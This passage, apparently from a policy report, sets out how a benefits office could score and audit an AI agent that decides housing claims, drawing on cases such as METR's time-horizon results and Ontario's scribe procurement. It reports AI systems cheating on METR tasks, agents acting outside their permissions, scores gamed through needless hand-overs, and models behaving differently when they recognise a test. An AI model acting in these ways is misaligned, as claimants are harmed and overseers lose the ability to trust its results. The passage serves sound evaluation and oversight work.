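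The middle figure was the least certain relative to its size, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The housing agent might similarly reach the right decision by opening a bank record it had no permission to read. The office should follow METR's usual practice and not count that decision as correct. It should not count the decision as a serious error either, since the claimant received the right amount. Dropping the claim from the sample would be the worst choice, because an agent may be most likely to break the rules on claims it can't otherwise decide.

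### Six measures for the replacement agent

The office settles on six measures, three of which are knock-out criteria.

| Measure | What the auditor counts | Required level | Knock-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | Decisions that match those of trained caseworkers | at least 95% | no |
| Serious errors | Eligible people who lose at least a month's support | at most 5 per 1,000 claims | yes |
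| Consistency | Claims with the same outcome in five separate runs | at least 95% | no |
| Results by group | Serious errors in each group of claimants that the office named in advance | at most 8 per 1,000 claims in any group | yes |
| Hand-over to staff | Claims on a published list that the agent passes to a caseworker, and other claims that it passes on needlessly | at least 90% of listed claims, at most 10% of others | no |
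| Actions outside its permission | Completed actions that the office has not authorised | none | yes |

The scorecard no longer measures speed separately. The office still publishes waiting times and the cost of each claim, and a delay counts as a serious error if it causes an eligible person to lose a month's support.

#### Consistency

An average success rate does not show whether an agent would decide the same claim the same way twice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports the average alongside the share of tasks that an agent completes successfully on every run. Suppose two agents each decide 100 claims five times. Agent A decides 90 correctly every time and 10 wrongly every time. Agent B decides 50 correctly every time and the other 50 correctly in four runs out of five. Both average 90%, but the share decided correctly on every run is 90% for A and 50%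 for B. The office can look for whatever A's 10 failures have in common and send similar claims to staff, whereas the outcome for half of B's claimants depends partly on chance.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed 12 measures of reliability and applied them to 15 models. They took tasks from a general assistant set and a simulated customer service desk, and ran each task five times. For each task they calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. They then averaged the scores over all tasks.

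All the models were only modestly consistent on this measure. Across two years of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for predicting how an agent would handle housing claims, but the results are reason enough for the office to run its own test.

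The formula also gives a score of 1 to a task that an agent fails every time. Agent A would score 1 for consistency even though it gets the same 10 claims wrong every time, while B would score 0.68. The office should therefore always read consistency alongside correctness. To test the replacement agent, the auditor runs it five times on copies of each of 400 past claims, with some of the claimants' statements reworded, in a system that cannot send letters or payments.

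#### Results by group

A low overall error rate can hide a high one among a small group. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 claimants apply through an interpreter, and the agent makes 72 serious errors in their claims and 120 in everyone else's. The overall rate is 4.8 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 5. But the rate is 18 per 1,000 for people using an interpreter and 3.3 for the rest.

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that fairness sometimes means equal performance between groups and sometimes a minimum standard for every group. The office chooses a minimum standard because an agent could meet an equality requirement by treating every group equally badly. It also names the groups in advance. Otherwise, someone who wanted to remove the agent could try dozens of ways of dividing the claimants until one small group happened to show a bad result.

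#### Hand-over to staff

The office publishes a list of claims that need a caseworker, such as those from people fleeing domestic violence and those with conflicting income records. An agent that passes on a claim without its documents has not handed it over properly. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring whether the agent asks for help at the right moment, how long a person takes to respond and gain control of the case, what information reaches them, and what the agent does in the meantime. The office is responsible for slow staff, so the agent should fail only on the parts it controls, including any letter it sends while the claim is waiting.

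#### Actions outside its permission

Hsu and colleagues recommend two lists for each agent, one of permitted and one of prohibited actions. The housing agent may read applications, compare incomes, write to claimants and record decisions. It may not change bank details, open the records of people who have not made a claim or give another agent access to the system. The auditor counts completed violations and reports blocked attempts separately. Blocked attempts harm nobody, but a sudden increase could mean that the agent will do damage if a control fails.

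Some violations will reveal a mistake by the office. For example, its policy might allow the agent only to read income records, but the account it gave the agent can also change them. The agent should still fail if it changes a record, because claimants need protection no matter who set up the account. The contract can settle separately whether the office owes the provider money for its part in the failure.

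### Why an average can pass a harmful agent

Suppose the office's first scorecard had combined its measures in a weighted average, with no knock-out criterion and a pass mark of 80 out of 100. Each percentage in the audit counts as that many marks, and a median time within the limit earns full marks. For serious errors, the agent starts with 100 marks and loses five for each error per 1,000 claims.

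| Measure | Weight | Auditor's finding | Marks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 95.2% | 95.2 | 38.1 |
| Serious errors | 20% | 11 per 1,000 | 45 | 9.0 |
| Difficult cases referred | 20% | 91% | 91 | 18.2 |
| Time to a decision | 20% | 1 day | 100 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **85.3** |

The agent that wrongly took a month's support from 440 people would have passed comfortably. If its other results had stayed the same, it could have made 16 serious errors per 1,000 claims and still scored just over 80. That error rate would have affected 640 people a quarter, compared with the 200 that the knock-out criterion allows.

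A heavier weight helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. If serious errors made up 40% of the total and the other three measures 20% each, this agent would score about 75 and fail. But an agent with full marks on the other three could still pass with 10 serious errors per 1,000, twice the limit. Any weighted average sets a rate at which speed or convenience can pay for harm. A knock-out criterion removes that exchange:

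*pass only if Σ wᵢsᵢ ≥ P and every knock-out measure meets its own limit*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of measure *i*, *sᵢ* is its score and *P* is the overall pass mark.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Hsu and colleagues use no combined score. They would set minimum results before testing begins and refuse to certify an agent that missed a critical minimum, however well it performed on average. The office follows Hsu and colleagues because it has to decide whether one agent may continue. An average would be more useful for ranking several acceptable agents when the contract comes up for renewal.

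Each added knock-out criterion makes a sound agent more likely to fail by chance. If a sound agent had a 5% chance of failing each of three independent criteria through bad luck, it would have a 14% chance of failing at least one. With six criteria, the chance would be 26%. The office therefore reserves knock-out criteria for serious harm and unauthorised actions.

### Ontario's test of medical scribes

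The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Supply Ontario used a points system without minimum scores. AI scribes have less freedom than the housing agent, and Supply Ontario was choosing suppliers rather than punishing them, but it also had to decide how much an accurate result should count.

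Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations between health professionals and patients. The bidders ran the recordings through their systems and submitted the notes, which medical professionals assessed. The notes from all 20 approved suppliers contained inaccuracies. Nine systems invented information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

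These errors had little effect on the suppliers' scores because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%. A supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Suppliers needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion at this stage. A bidder could therefore have scored zero for accuracy, system security and controls on bias and still have reached 371, because the other criteria were worth 407 points. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

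The test was also easy to manipulate. Bidders produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that a bidder could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best version. There is no evidence that any bidder did this, but it could have made a system that produces a good note once in five attempts look as good as one that produces a good note every time.

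Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said that the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the systems, not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He also said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). His first point is a fair limit on the findings, since two recordings are too few to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, and the test did not show that any patient had come to harm. But the test was meant to decide which systems health professionals could buy through the province, and the ones that made these errors passed.

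His second point depends on what doctors do in practice. Under official guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. A busy doctor may well miss a plausible sentence about a symptom the patient never mentioned.

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the first change because it considered the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria appropriate, but it agreed to introduce minimum scores for future AI purchases. Of the two changes, this was the better one to accept, because good marks elsewhere can make up for a low score on even a heavily weighted criterion. The benefit will depend on how high Supply Ontario sets the minimum for accuracy, and its reply mentioned only security and privacy when it explained the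 purpose of the change.

### How providers can game the measures

When a low score can end a contract, a provider may find it cheaper to improve the score than the service. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise an agent for reliability measures without fixing the causes of its failures. The office's best defence is to pair each measure with another that gets worse when someone manipulates the first.

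#### Handing over hard cases

The simplest method is to stop deciding hard cases. The replacement agent gets 21% of incomplete applications wrong, so its provider could programme it to send all 6,000 of them to caseworkers. It would then be right on 97% of the claims it decided, the same score the provider could have got by leaving incomplete applications out of the count. At 40 minutes a claim, the caseworkers would have 4,000 extra hours of work in the quarter, enough for about nine full-time staff.

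*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) makes this visible by reporting three figures together: accuracy on the questions a model answers, the share of questions it answers, and wrong answers as a share of all questions. The housing agent's accuracy rises from 94.3% to 97%, while the share of claims it decides falls from 100% to 85%. Its wrong decisions fall from 57 to 25.5 per 1,000 claims received. The paper uses "lost value" for questions that a model declined but would have answered correctly. The agent would have decided 4,740 of the 6,000 incomplete claims correctly, so almost four in five of the new hand-overs were unnecessary in that sense.

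But nobody knows in advance which claims those are, and handing over all 6,000 could still be the right policy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with an accurate sense of its own ability should hand over a case when

*p < 1 − h/w*

where *p* is the probability that its decision is correct, *h* is the cost of a hand-over and *w* is the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a caseworker's time costs £20 a claim and a wrong decision costs the claimant and the office £200 in total. The agent should hand over any claim on which it is less than 90% likely to be right. That includes incomplete applications, on which it is right 79% of the time. Deciding one would cost £42 on average, against £20 for the hand-over. If a wrong decision cost only £60, the threshold would fall to 67% and the agent should decide these claims itself.

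The office should set these costs, because models apply very different thresholds when nobody sets one for them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about loan approvals, hotel bookings and other matters. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano handed over most decisions until its accuracy reached about 91%. If the provider replaced one model with another, thousands of housing claims could move to or from the caseworkers without anyone deciding that they should. If the office wants staff to handle incomplete applications, it should add those applications to its published list and hire enough people beforehand. Otherwise, the 10% limit on needless hand-overs will catch the change.

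#### Testing both sides of the decision

The auditor can also test an agent with pairs of nearly identical cases. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs in which an agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 got fewer than half. A model's ability to hold back was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks, so a more capable model won't necessarily make better hand-overs.

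Some agents declined a task only after they had begun acting on it. One cancelled a flight before finding that it could not book the replacement the customer wanted. Liu and colleagues therefore checked each agent's actions as well as its final message. Software generated the tasks and each model attempted them only once, so the scores are a rough guide to how often such failures happen in real services. The method is easy to adapt to housing claims. One application could contain the claimant's payslip, and an otherwise identical one could contain a payslip in somebody else's name. The agent would fail if it sent a refusal letter on the second claim before asking a caseworker for help.

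Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to decline. *EARS* (2026) trained a customer-segmentation agent to recognise requests it should not answer. Its correctness rose from 61.9% to 82.7% on a workload in which almost a quarter of requests probably called for refusal. Compared with expert judgements, 93% of the system's refusals were justified, but it caught only 70% of the requests it should have refused. A provider that quoted only the 93% would leave out the missed cases, which in a benefits office could do more harm than unjustified refusals.

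#### Other ways to improve a score

An agent could avoid wrongful refusals by approving every claim, but if a fifth of applicants were ineligible, only 80% of its decisions would be correct. The scorecard therefore needs to measure overall accuracy as well as serious errors such as wrongful refusals, even though a wrongful refusal usually harms a claimant more than a wrongful approval harms the office.

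An agent could also ask claimants for one document after another until some gave up. To discourage this, the auditor should sample abandoned claims and work out how many of those claimants were eligible, and the office should compare the abandonment rate with the rate when caseworkers handled the claims. The provider could also improve one quarter's result by leaving difficult claims until the next. Assigning each claim to the quarter it arrived in, and scoring that quarter only after a fixed period, would prevent this.

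A hand-over can also leave the agent making the decision in practice. The agent might pass a claim to a caseworker with a recommended refusal and a button to approve the refusal. Hsu and colleagues suggest examining how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also describe a test in which someone occasionally inserts a harmless but incorrect proposal, blocked from taking effect, and records whether the reviewer notices. If caseworkers approved 18 out of 20 such proposals, the office should treat the agent as the real decision-maker.

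### Publishing the rules before measuring begins

The office should publish the task, the claims that count, the definitions, the measures, the required levels and the knock-out criteria before the first quarter starts, along with how it will treat missing data and results that the agent obtained by breaking the rules. If METR had decided how to treat cheating only after seeing the three results, anyone who disliked the answer could have accused it of picking a convenient one. A benefits office that set its rules after seeing the results could face the same accusation, whether it wanted to keep its agent or get rid of it.

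The provider should have a chance to object to the draft. It may know, for example, that the office's income records arrive two days late, which causes some apparent errors. The office can then decide whether to fix the records or adjust the measure. A provider that signs the contract after this discussion will find it harder to claim later that the definition of a serious error was unreasonable.

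Publishing the scorecard's rules makes gaming easier, because the provider learns exactly what the office will count. The office should still publish them, but keep the sampled claims and the paired test cases secret until the auditor has finished with them. It should also replace the test cases regularly, because a provider could train an agent on any it had seen.

Some flaws in the scorecard will show up only after measuring begins. Halfway through the quarter, the office might discover that the agent has been sending tenants correct decisions in a language they can't read. It should help those tenants immediately, and it can suspend the agent if they are in danger of losing support. But it should score the current quarter under the rules it published, and add a measure of clear communication only from the next quarter.

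## Auditing the scores

The provider supplies most of the figures on the benefits office's scorecard, and it could lose the contract if they are bad. *Recommendations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, states that an audit should at least be able to test claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. The housing agent's provider makes six claims about performance, and an auditor can test each against the office's own records.

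### The audit step by step

The auditor starts by confirming which agent earned the scores. Suppose the provider replaced the underlying model after nine weeks of a 13-week quarter. The old version would have handled about 27,700 claims and the new one about 12,300, and each needs its own score. Each log entry should show the version and settings used, so that the auditor can separate the results and compare the set-up with what the office approved. If another company hosts the model and can change it without notice, the auditor can also run the same secret test claims every week and investigate when the answers change.

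Next, the auditor collects the logs from a place where the provider cannot edit them. The simplest way is to have the agent write each entry straight to storage that the office controls, where nobody can change or delete it. McMullen recommends a record signed at each step, which an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since the agent wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the agent made one for every claim. The same limit applies to logs held by a government, such as those in the UAE's control tower. The auditor therefore compares the logs with records that the agent did not create, such as the list of applications received, the letters sent and the payments made.

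The auditor then draws a random sample from the list of applications. The draw should happen after the provider has submitted its figures, because otherwise the provider could correct the sampled claims first. To avoid suspicion of hand-picking, the auditor can announce the selection method in advance and base it on a number nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery on a named date.

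Some groups are too small for a simple random sample to measure their error rates precisely. If a tenth of claimants apply through an interpreter, a sample of 2,000 claims will include only about 200 of theirs. The auditor can draw extra claims from that group, but must then weight each group's results by its share of all claims. In the earlier example, the agent made 18 serious errors per 1,000 claims from people using an interpreter and 3.3 per 1,000 from everyone else. A sample of 1,000 claims from each group would contain about 21 serious errors, or 10.7 per 1,000, and the agent would seem to fail badly. Weighting gives the correct overall rate of 4.8 per 1,000, which passes.

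Qualified people now re-mark the sampled claims under the scorecard's rules, without seeing the agent's decisions. They should come from another region if possible, because the office's own caseworkers may fear losing their jobs to the agent, or having to take on its work if it is withdrawn, and either fear could affect their judgement. Someone must also check whether each eligible claimant lost any support. Payment records will usually show this, but for an abandoned claim the auditor may have to telephone the applicant.

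The auditor should compare the results with the provider's report claim by claim, because different causes can produce the same total but call for different responses. In the original audit, the provider's rate implied about eight serious errors in the sample, and the auditor found 22. If the claimants in the other 14 cases never won an appeal, the cause is the provider's narrow definition of a serious error. If those 14 claims are missing from the provider's log, someone has lost or deleted records. If the log lists them as correct even though the claimants won appeals, the provider may have reported falsely.

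Finally, the auditor publishes both sets of figures and the reason for each important difference, without details that could identify claimants. It should do this even when the agent passes, because a provider whose figures are always slightly too favourable may never fail an audit, and other customers would want to know this before signing a contract.

### When nobody kept the records

Most of these steps depend on written records. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a report on how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. Managers and data scientists told the inspector that they had done the checks. But FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and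 the other four had no testing documentation. Officials agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority.

In four of the five cases, the inspector could not confirm from documents that IRS staff had done every check properly, though they may well have. Neither could anyone who wanted to repeat the checks. Five cases are too few to describe the whole agency, and the report covered data quality, not the accuracy of decisions. The IRS agreed to standardise its checks and to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems. The federal deadline for those assessments had passed in April.

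In June the same inspector also reported that the IRS had expanded live chat and chatbots for people with unpaid tax without reliable performance measures, according to MeriTalk. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency's inventory of AI uses omitted several tools that officials said they had contracted to help build criminal cases. An auditor who relies on such an inventory will never sample the missing tools.

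When serious errors are rare, even a few missing records can prevent an auditor from determining whether an agent passed. Suppose the limit is 5 serious errors per 1,000 claims. The auditor samples 2,000 housing claims, finds eight serious errors, and has no usable records for 40 of the other claims. If the agent handled all 40 correctly, its rate is 4 per 1,000 and it passes. If it got all 40 seriously wrong, its rate is 24 per 1,000. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the auditor cannot prove that the agent met the limit. The contract should therefore make the provider responsible for complete logs and treat missing records as a failure to show that the agent passed. Otherwise, a provider with a failing agent could benefit from losing records. If the office lost them, it should pay for a new sample and not blame the provider.

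### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's internal audit team | Immediate access to claims, but to the software only if the contract allows it | Knows the housing rules, may lack software expertise | Mostly staff time | Weak if the team reports to whoever promoted the agent |
| Auditor that the provider chooses and pays | Good access to the software, but needs the office's permission to see claims | Often strong on software, weaker on housing rules | Nothing directly, though the provider may raise its price | Weak, because the provider can choose someone else next time |
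| Government auditor | Legal powers over the office, but not always over a private provider | Strong on evidence and public services, may need technical help | Public money and a place in a crowded work programme | Strong towards the provider, less so if the government can cut its budget |
| Auditor that a third party assigns | Whatever the contract guarantees | Depends on who is on the list | A full fee plus the cost of running the scheme | Strong if the third party has no stake in the agent |

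An auditor hired by the provider has a reason to pass the agent even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose it charges £100,000 a quarter, whatever it finds. If it fails the agent, it still receives this quarter's fee, but it may lose the next three years of work, worth £1.2 million. A third party can remove that incentive by collecting the fee from the provider, choosing the auditor and re-marking a few of the claims the auditor marked. The auditor's future work then depends on whether its marks were right. The third party also needs to be independent of providers. If an association of AI providers ran the scheme, its members could exclude strict auditors.

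NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) uses the term "audit-washing", coined by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, for weak audits that misrepresent a system's performance or risks. Public commenters responding to the agency's request disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before all the criteria had been agreed. The lack of agreed criteria is a serious objection to auditing an AI system for something as broad as trustworthiness. It matters less for the housing agent, because the office and the provider agreed on the definitions in their contract. The auditor still has choices to make, such as how to treat claims with missing documents, so NTIA was right to ask auditors to disclose their methods and independence criteria.

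The benefits office would probably do best to combine internal and outside audits. Its own team could re-mark a few hundred claims each quarter to catch a sudden deterioration early. An outside auditor not chosen by the provider could examine a full sample in randomly picked quarters and before any withdrawal. The provider would then have to expect a full audit at any time, without the office having to pay for one every quarter.

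### What California and Illinois require

Three state laws from 2026 set rules for AI audits. California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or have interests that would impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months. Its report must explain the basis for the results and disclose important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

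An early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they work on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the client soon afterward has a reason to be lenient.

AB 1405 would probably not cover an audit of the housing agent's scores. A covered audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for compliance with state law. Re-marking 2,000 claims to see whether an agent met the pass mark in a contract seems to fall outside that definition, unless another state law required the same level of accuracy.

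California's SB 813 requires the same agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but payment may not depend on the result. The criteria refer to systems "in operation", so a designated organisation might be well suited to auditing a deployed agent. But no company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A company may still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from its AI, having been audited to a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

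Illinois SB 315 requires some AI developers to undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

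Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor receives all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require it to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

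The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The housing agent's 440 serious errors would not come close to meeting this definition.

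None of the three laws therefore requires anyone to audit how well a deployed agent does its work. A public buyer can still copy the laws' better provisions into a contract, especially California's rule on disclosing gaps in the evidence. The contract should also say who chooses the auditor, because all three laws leave that choice to the company. Before the audit begins, the buyer should secure the right to publish the result. Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. A provider that took this advice might try to keep an unfavourable report private.

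### AI models as markers

Marking a sample of 2,000 claims by hand costs £80,000, because two caseworkers decide each claim at £20 per decision. Marking all 40,000 claims from the quarter this way would cost £1.6 million. If an AI model could mark a claim for 20p, it could mark them all for £8,000. It could also look for wrongly refused claimants whom a sample would miss.

AI markers make mistakes that don't necessarily cancel out, as Rystrøm and colleagues found when they used a language model to sort benchmark papers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that an AI marker's raw scores are biased estimates of accuracy.

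Suppose an AI marker accepts 97% of the housing agent's correct decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. If the agent is right 95.2% of the time, its raw score would be 93.3%, and the office would fail it even though it had met the 95% requirement. A more lenient marker could pass an agent that should fail. If the marker accepted 99% of correct decisions and half of the wrong ones, an agent that was right 94% of the time would score 96.1%.

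An auditor can correct the score by having people mark some of the same claims. This shows how often the AI marker is right about each kind of decision. The standard correction is

*θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*

where *θ* is the estimated share of correct decisions, *p* is the share that the AI marker accepted, *q₁* is the share of correct decisions that it accepts and *q₀* is the share of wrong decisions that it rejects. For the first marker, this gives (0.933 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 95.2%.

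The denominator, often called *J*, measures how well the marker distinguishes correct decisions from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one that accepts wrong decisions as often as correct ones. As *J* approaches 0, small errors in the other figures cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore recommends that evaluators report *q₀*, *q₁* and *J* with confidence intervals, and state whether they corrected the score.

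The paper also warns against assuming that a marker is equally reliable for every model it judges. If the provider's repaired agent explains its decisions more fluently, the marker might accept more of its mistakes. The auditor would then need new human marks, or the repair could look more successful than it was. When two systems are nearly equal, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

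*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds, however, that using human marks to correct AI marks can give an estimate that varies less than one from human marks alone, if the AI marker is accurate enough. It also shows that auditors can narrow the confidence interval by planning how many human marks to collect for each type of response. For the housing agent, people would check more of the decisions that the marker rejected, because wrong decisions are uncommon and a simple random sample would contain too few of them to estimate *q₀* well.

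Serious errors are even harder to measure because they are rare. Suppose the agent makes 440 serious errors in 40,000 claims, and the AI marker catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of all other claims. It would flag 396 serious errors and about 790 claims without one, giving a raw rate of about 30 per 1,000 when the true rate is 11. The auditor can correct for this only by knowing the false-flag rate very precisely. If the auditor believes it is 2% when it is really 1.5%, the corrected estimate falls to about 5.4 per 1,000, and an agent that clearly fails appears to be just over the limit.

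It is safer to have the AI marker flag claims and let people decide which contain serious errors. Caseworkers would re-mark all of the roughly 1,190 flagged claims and a random 2,000 of the rest. They would confirm the 396 serious errors among the flagged claims and expect to find about two in the random sample, which suggests that the marker missed about 40 in all. The estimated total would be about 435, very close to the true number. At £20 a decision, this would cost about £127,000, compared with £80,000 for the ordinary sample, but it would identify nearly 400 people who need the office's help instead of 22.

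The auditor should mix the flagged and unflagged claims so that caseworkers don't know which is which. It should also avoid marking the claims with the model the agent runs on, because that model could misread a payslip in the same way the agent did.

### Auditing the test itself

The scorecard also uses test claims, such as the copies that measure consistency, and the expected answers to those claims can be wrong. OpenAI reported similar errors in February 2026, when it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a real software project, and automated tests decide whether a model has fixed it. OpenAI had created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one, and three experts had independently reviewed each problem.

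The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-verified any fault they found. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 49 of them, the tests required unnecessary details. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

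OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A faulty test can make a model fail even when its solution works, so faulty tests should be more common among these problems than in the whole benchmark. The audit therefore supports only a minimum of 82 faulty problems out of 500, or about 16%, rather than the 297 that would result from applying 59.4% to the whole benchmark. Even this minimum is higher than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated, although the two organisations may have defined faults differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

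Choosing problems that o3 had failed also made it harder to find tests that are too lenient. Some tests may accept solutions that don't work, and most of these would be among the problems that o3 appeared to solve. OpenAI sells models that take this test, and a search that mainly finds overly strict tests makes its products look better. However, OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, and it published examples that other people can check. The benefits office should have someone who does not work for the provider review its test claims, both those the agent passed and those it failed.

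OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks, which suggests that this material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Flawed tests can therefore reward a model for memorising the answer and penalise another for solving the problem differently. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

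A secret and well-checked set of test claims avoids most of these problems, but AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The auditor must therefore sample live claims as well, and should use only those to score the agent on correct decisions and serious errors. If the agent gets 97% of test claims right but only 94% of live ones, it has missed the 95% requirement. The test claims may have been easier, or the agent may have noticed something artificial about them, such as invented addresses. The auditor should investigate the gap before the next quarter, but the office can act on the live result without waiting for an explanation.

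## Setting the pass mark and allowing for chance

An audit checks only a sample of an agent's live claims, so an agent that meets a 95% accuracy requirement can still score below it by chance. If its true accuracy is exactly 95%, it will score 94% or lower in about 2.5% of samples of 2,000 claims and about 18% of samples of 500. The office therefore has to decide how accurate an agent must be and how sure it needs to be that the agent fell short.

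### Where the number comes from

#### The law

A pass mark set in law gives every agency the same rule and prevents the people who bought the agent from choosing the mark themselves. But legislators seldom set one. The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement, for example, contains no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that EU product law usually states the required result and leaves the technical detail to standards. They expect the standard now in preparation to cover how providers select, measure and document accuracy, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. They think the level depends on which errors matter most, which a technical committee cannot settle.

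US law sets a pass mark for one large benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must generally pay part of the cost of the benefits. The rate is the sum of all overpayments and underpayments divided by all payments. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62% (USDA, 2026). According to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, only nine states and the U.S. Virgin Islands were below 6%.

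How well a legal pass mark works depends on what it measures. *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, notes that the payment error rate excludes refused applications and delays. A state could therefore meet the 6% mark while turning away eligible families.

#### The staff the agent replaced

If the agent must do at least as well as the caseworkers did, claimants are no worse off on average, and the office can defend the figure to the provider. The office still has to choose which caseworkers to use for the comparison. The British government faced a similar choice for self-driving vehicles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. The Law Commissions had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through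 their own fault, and the average driver. The department's draft uses the careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard, since the vehicles may be capable of more. Others said this would delay vehicles that could already save lives. The standard isn't final, because the government plans to put the statement of safety principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

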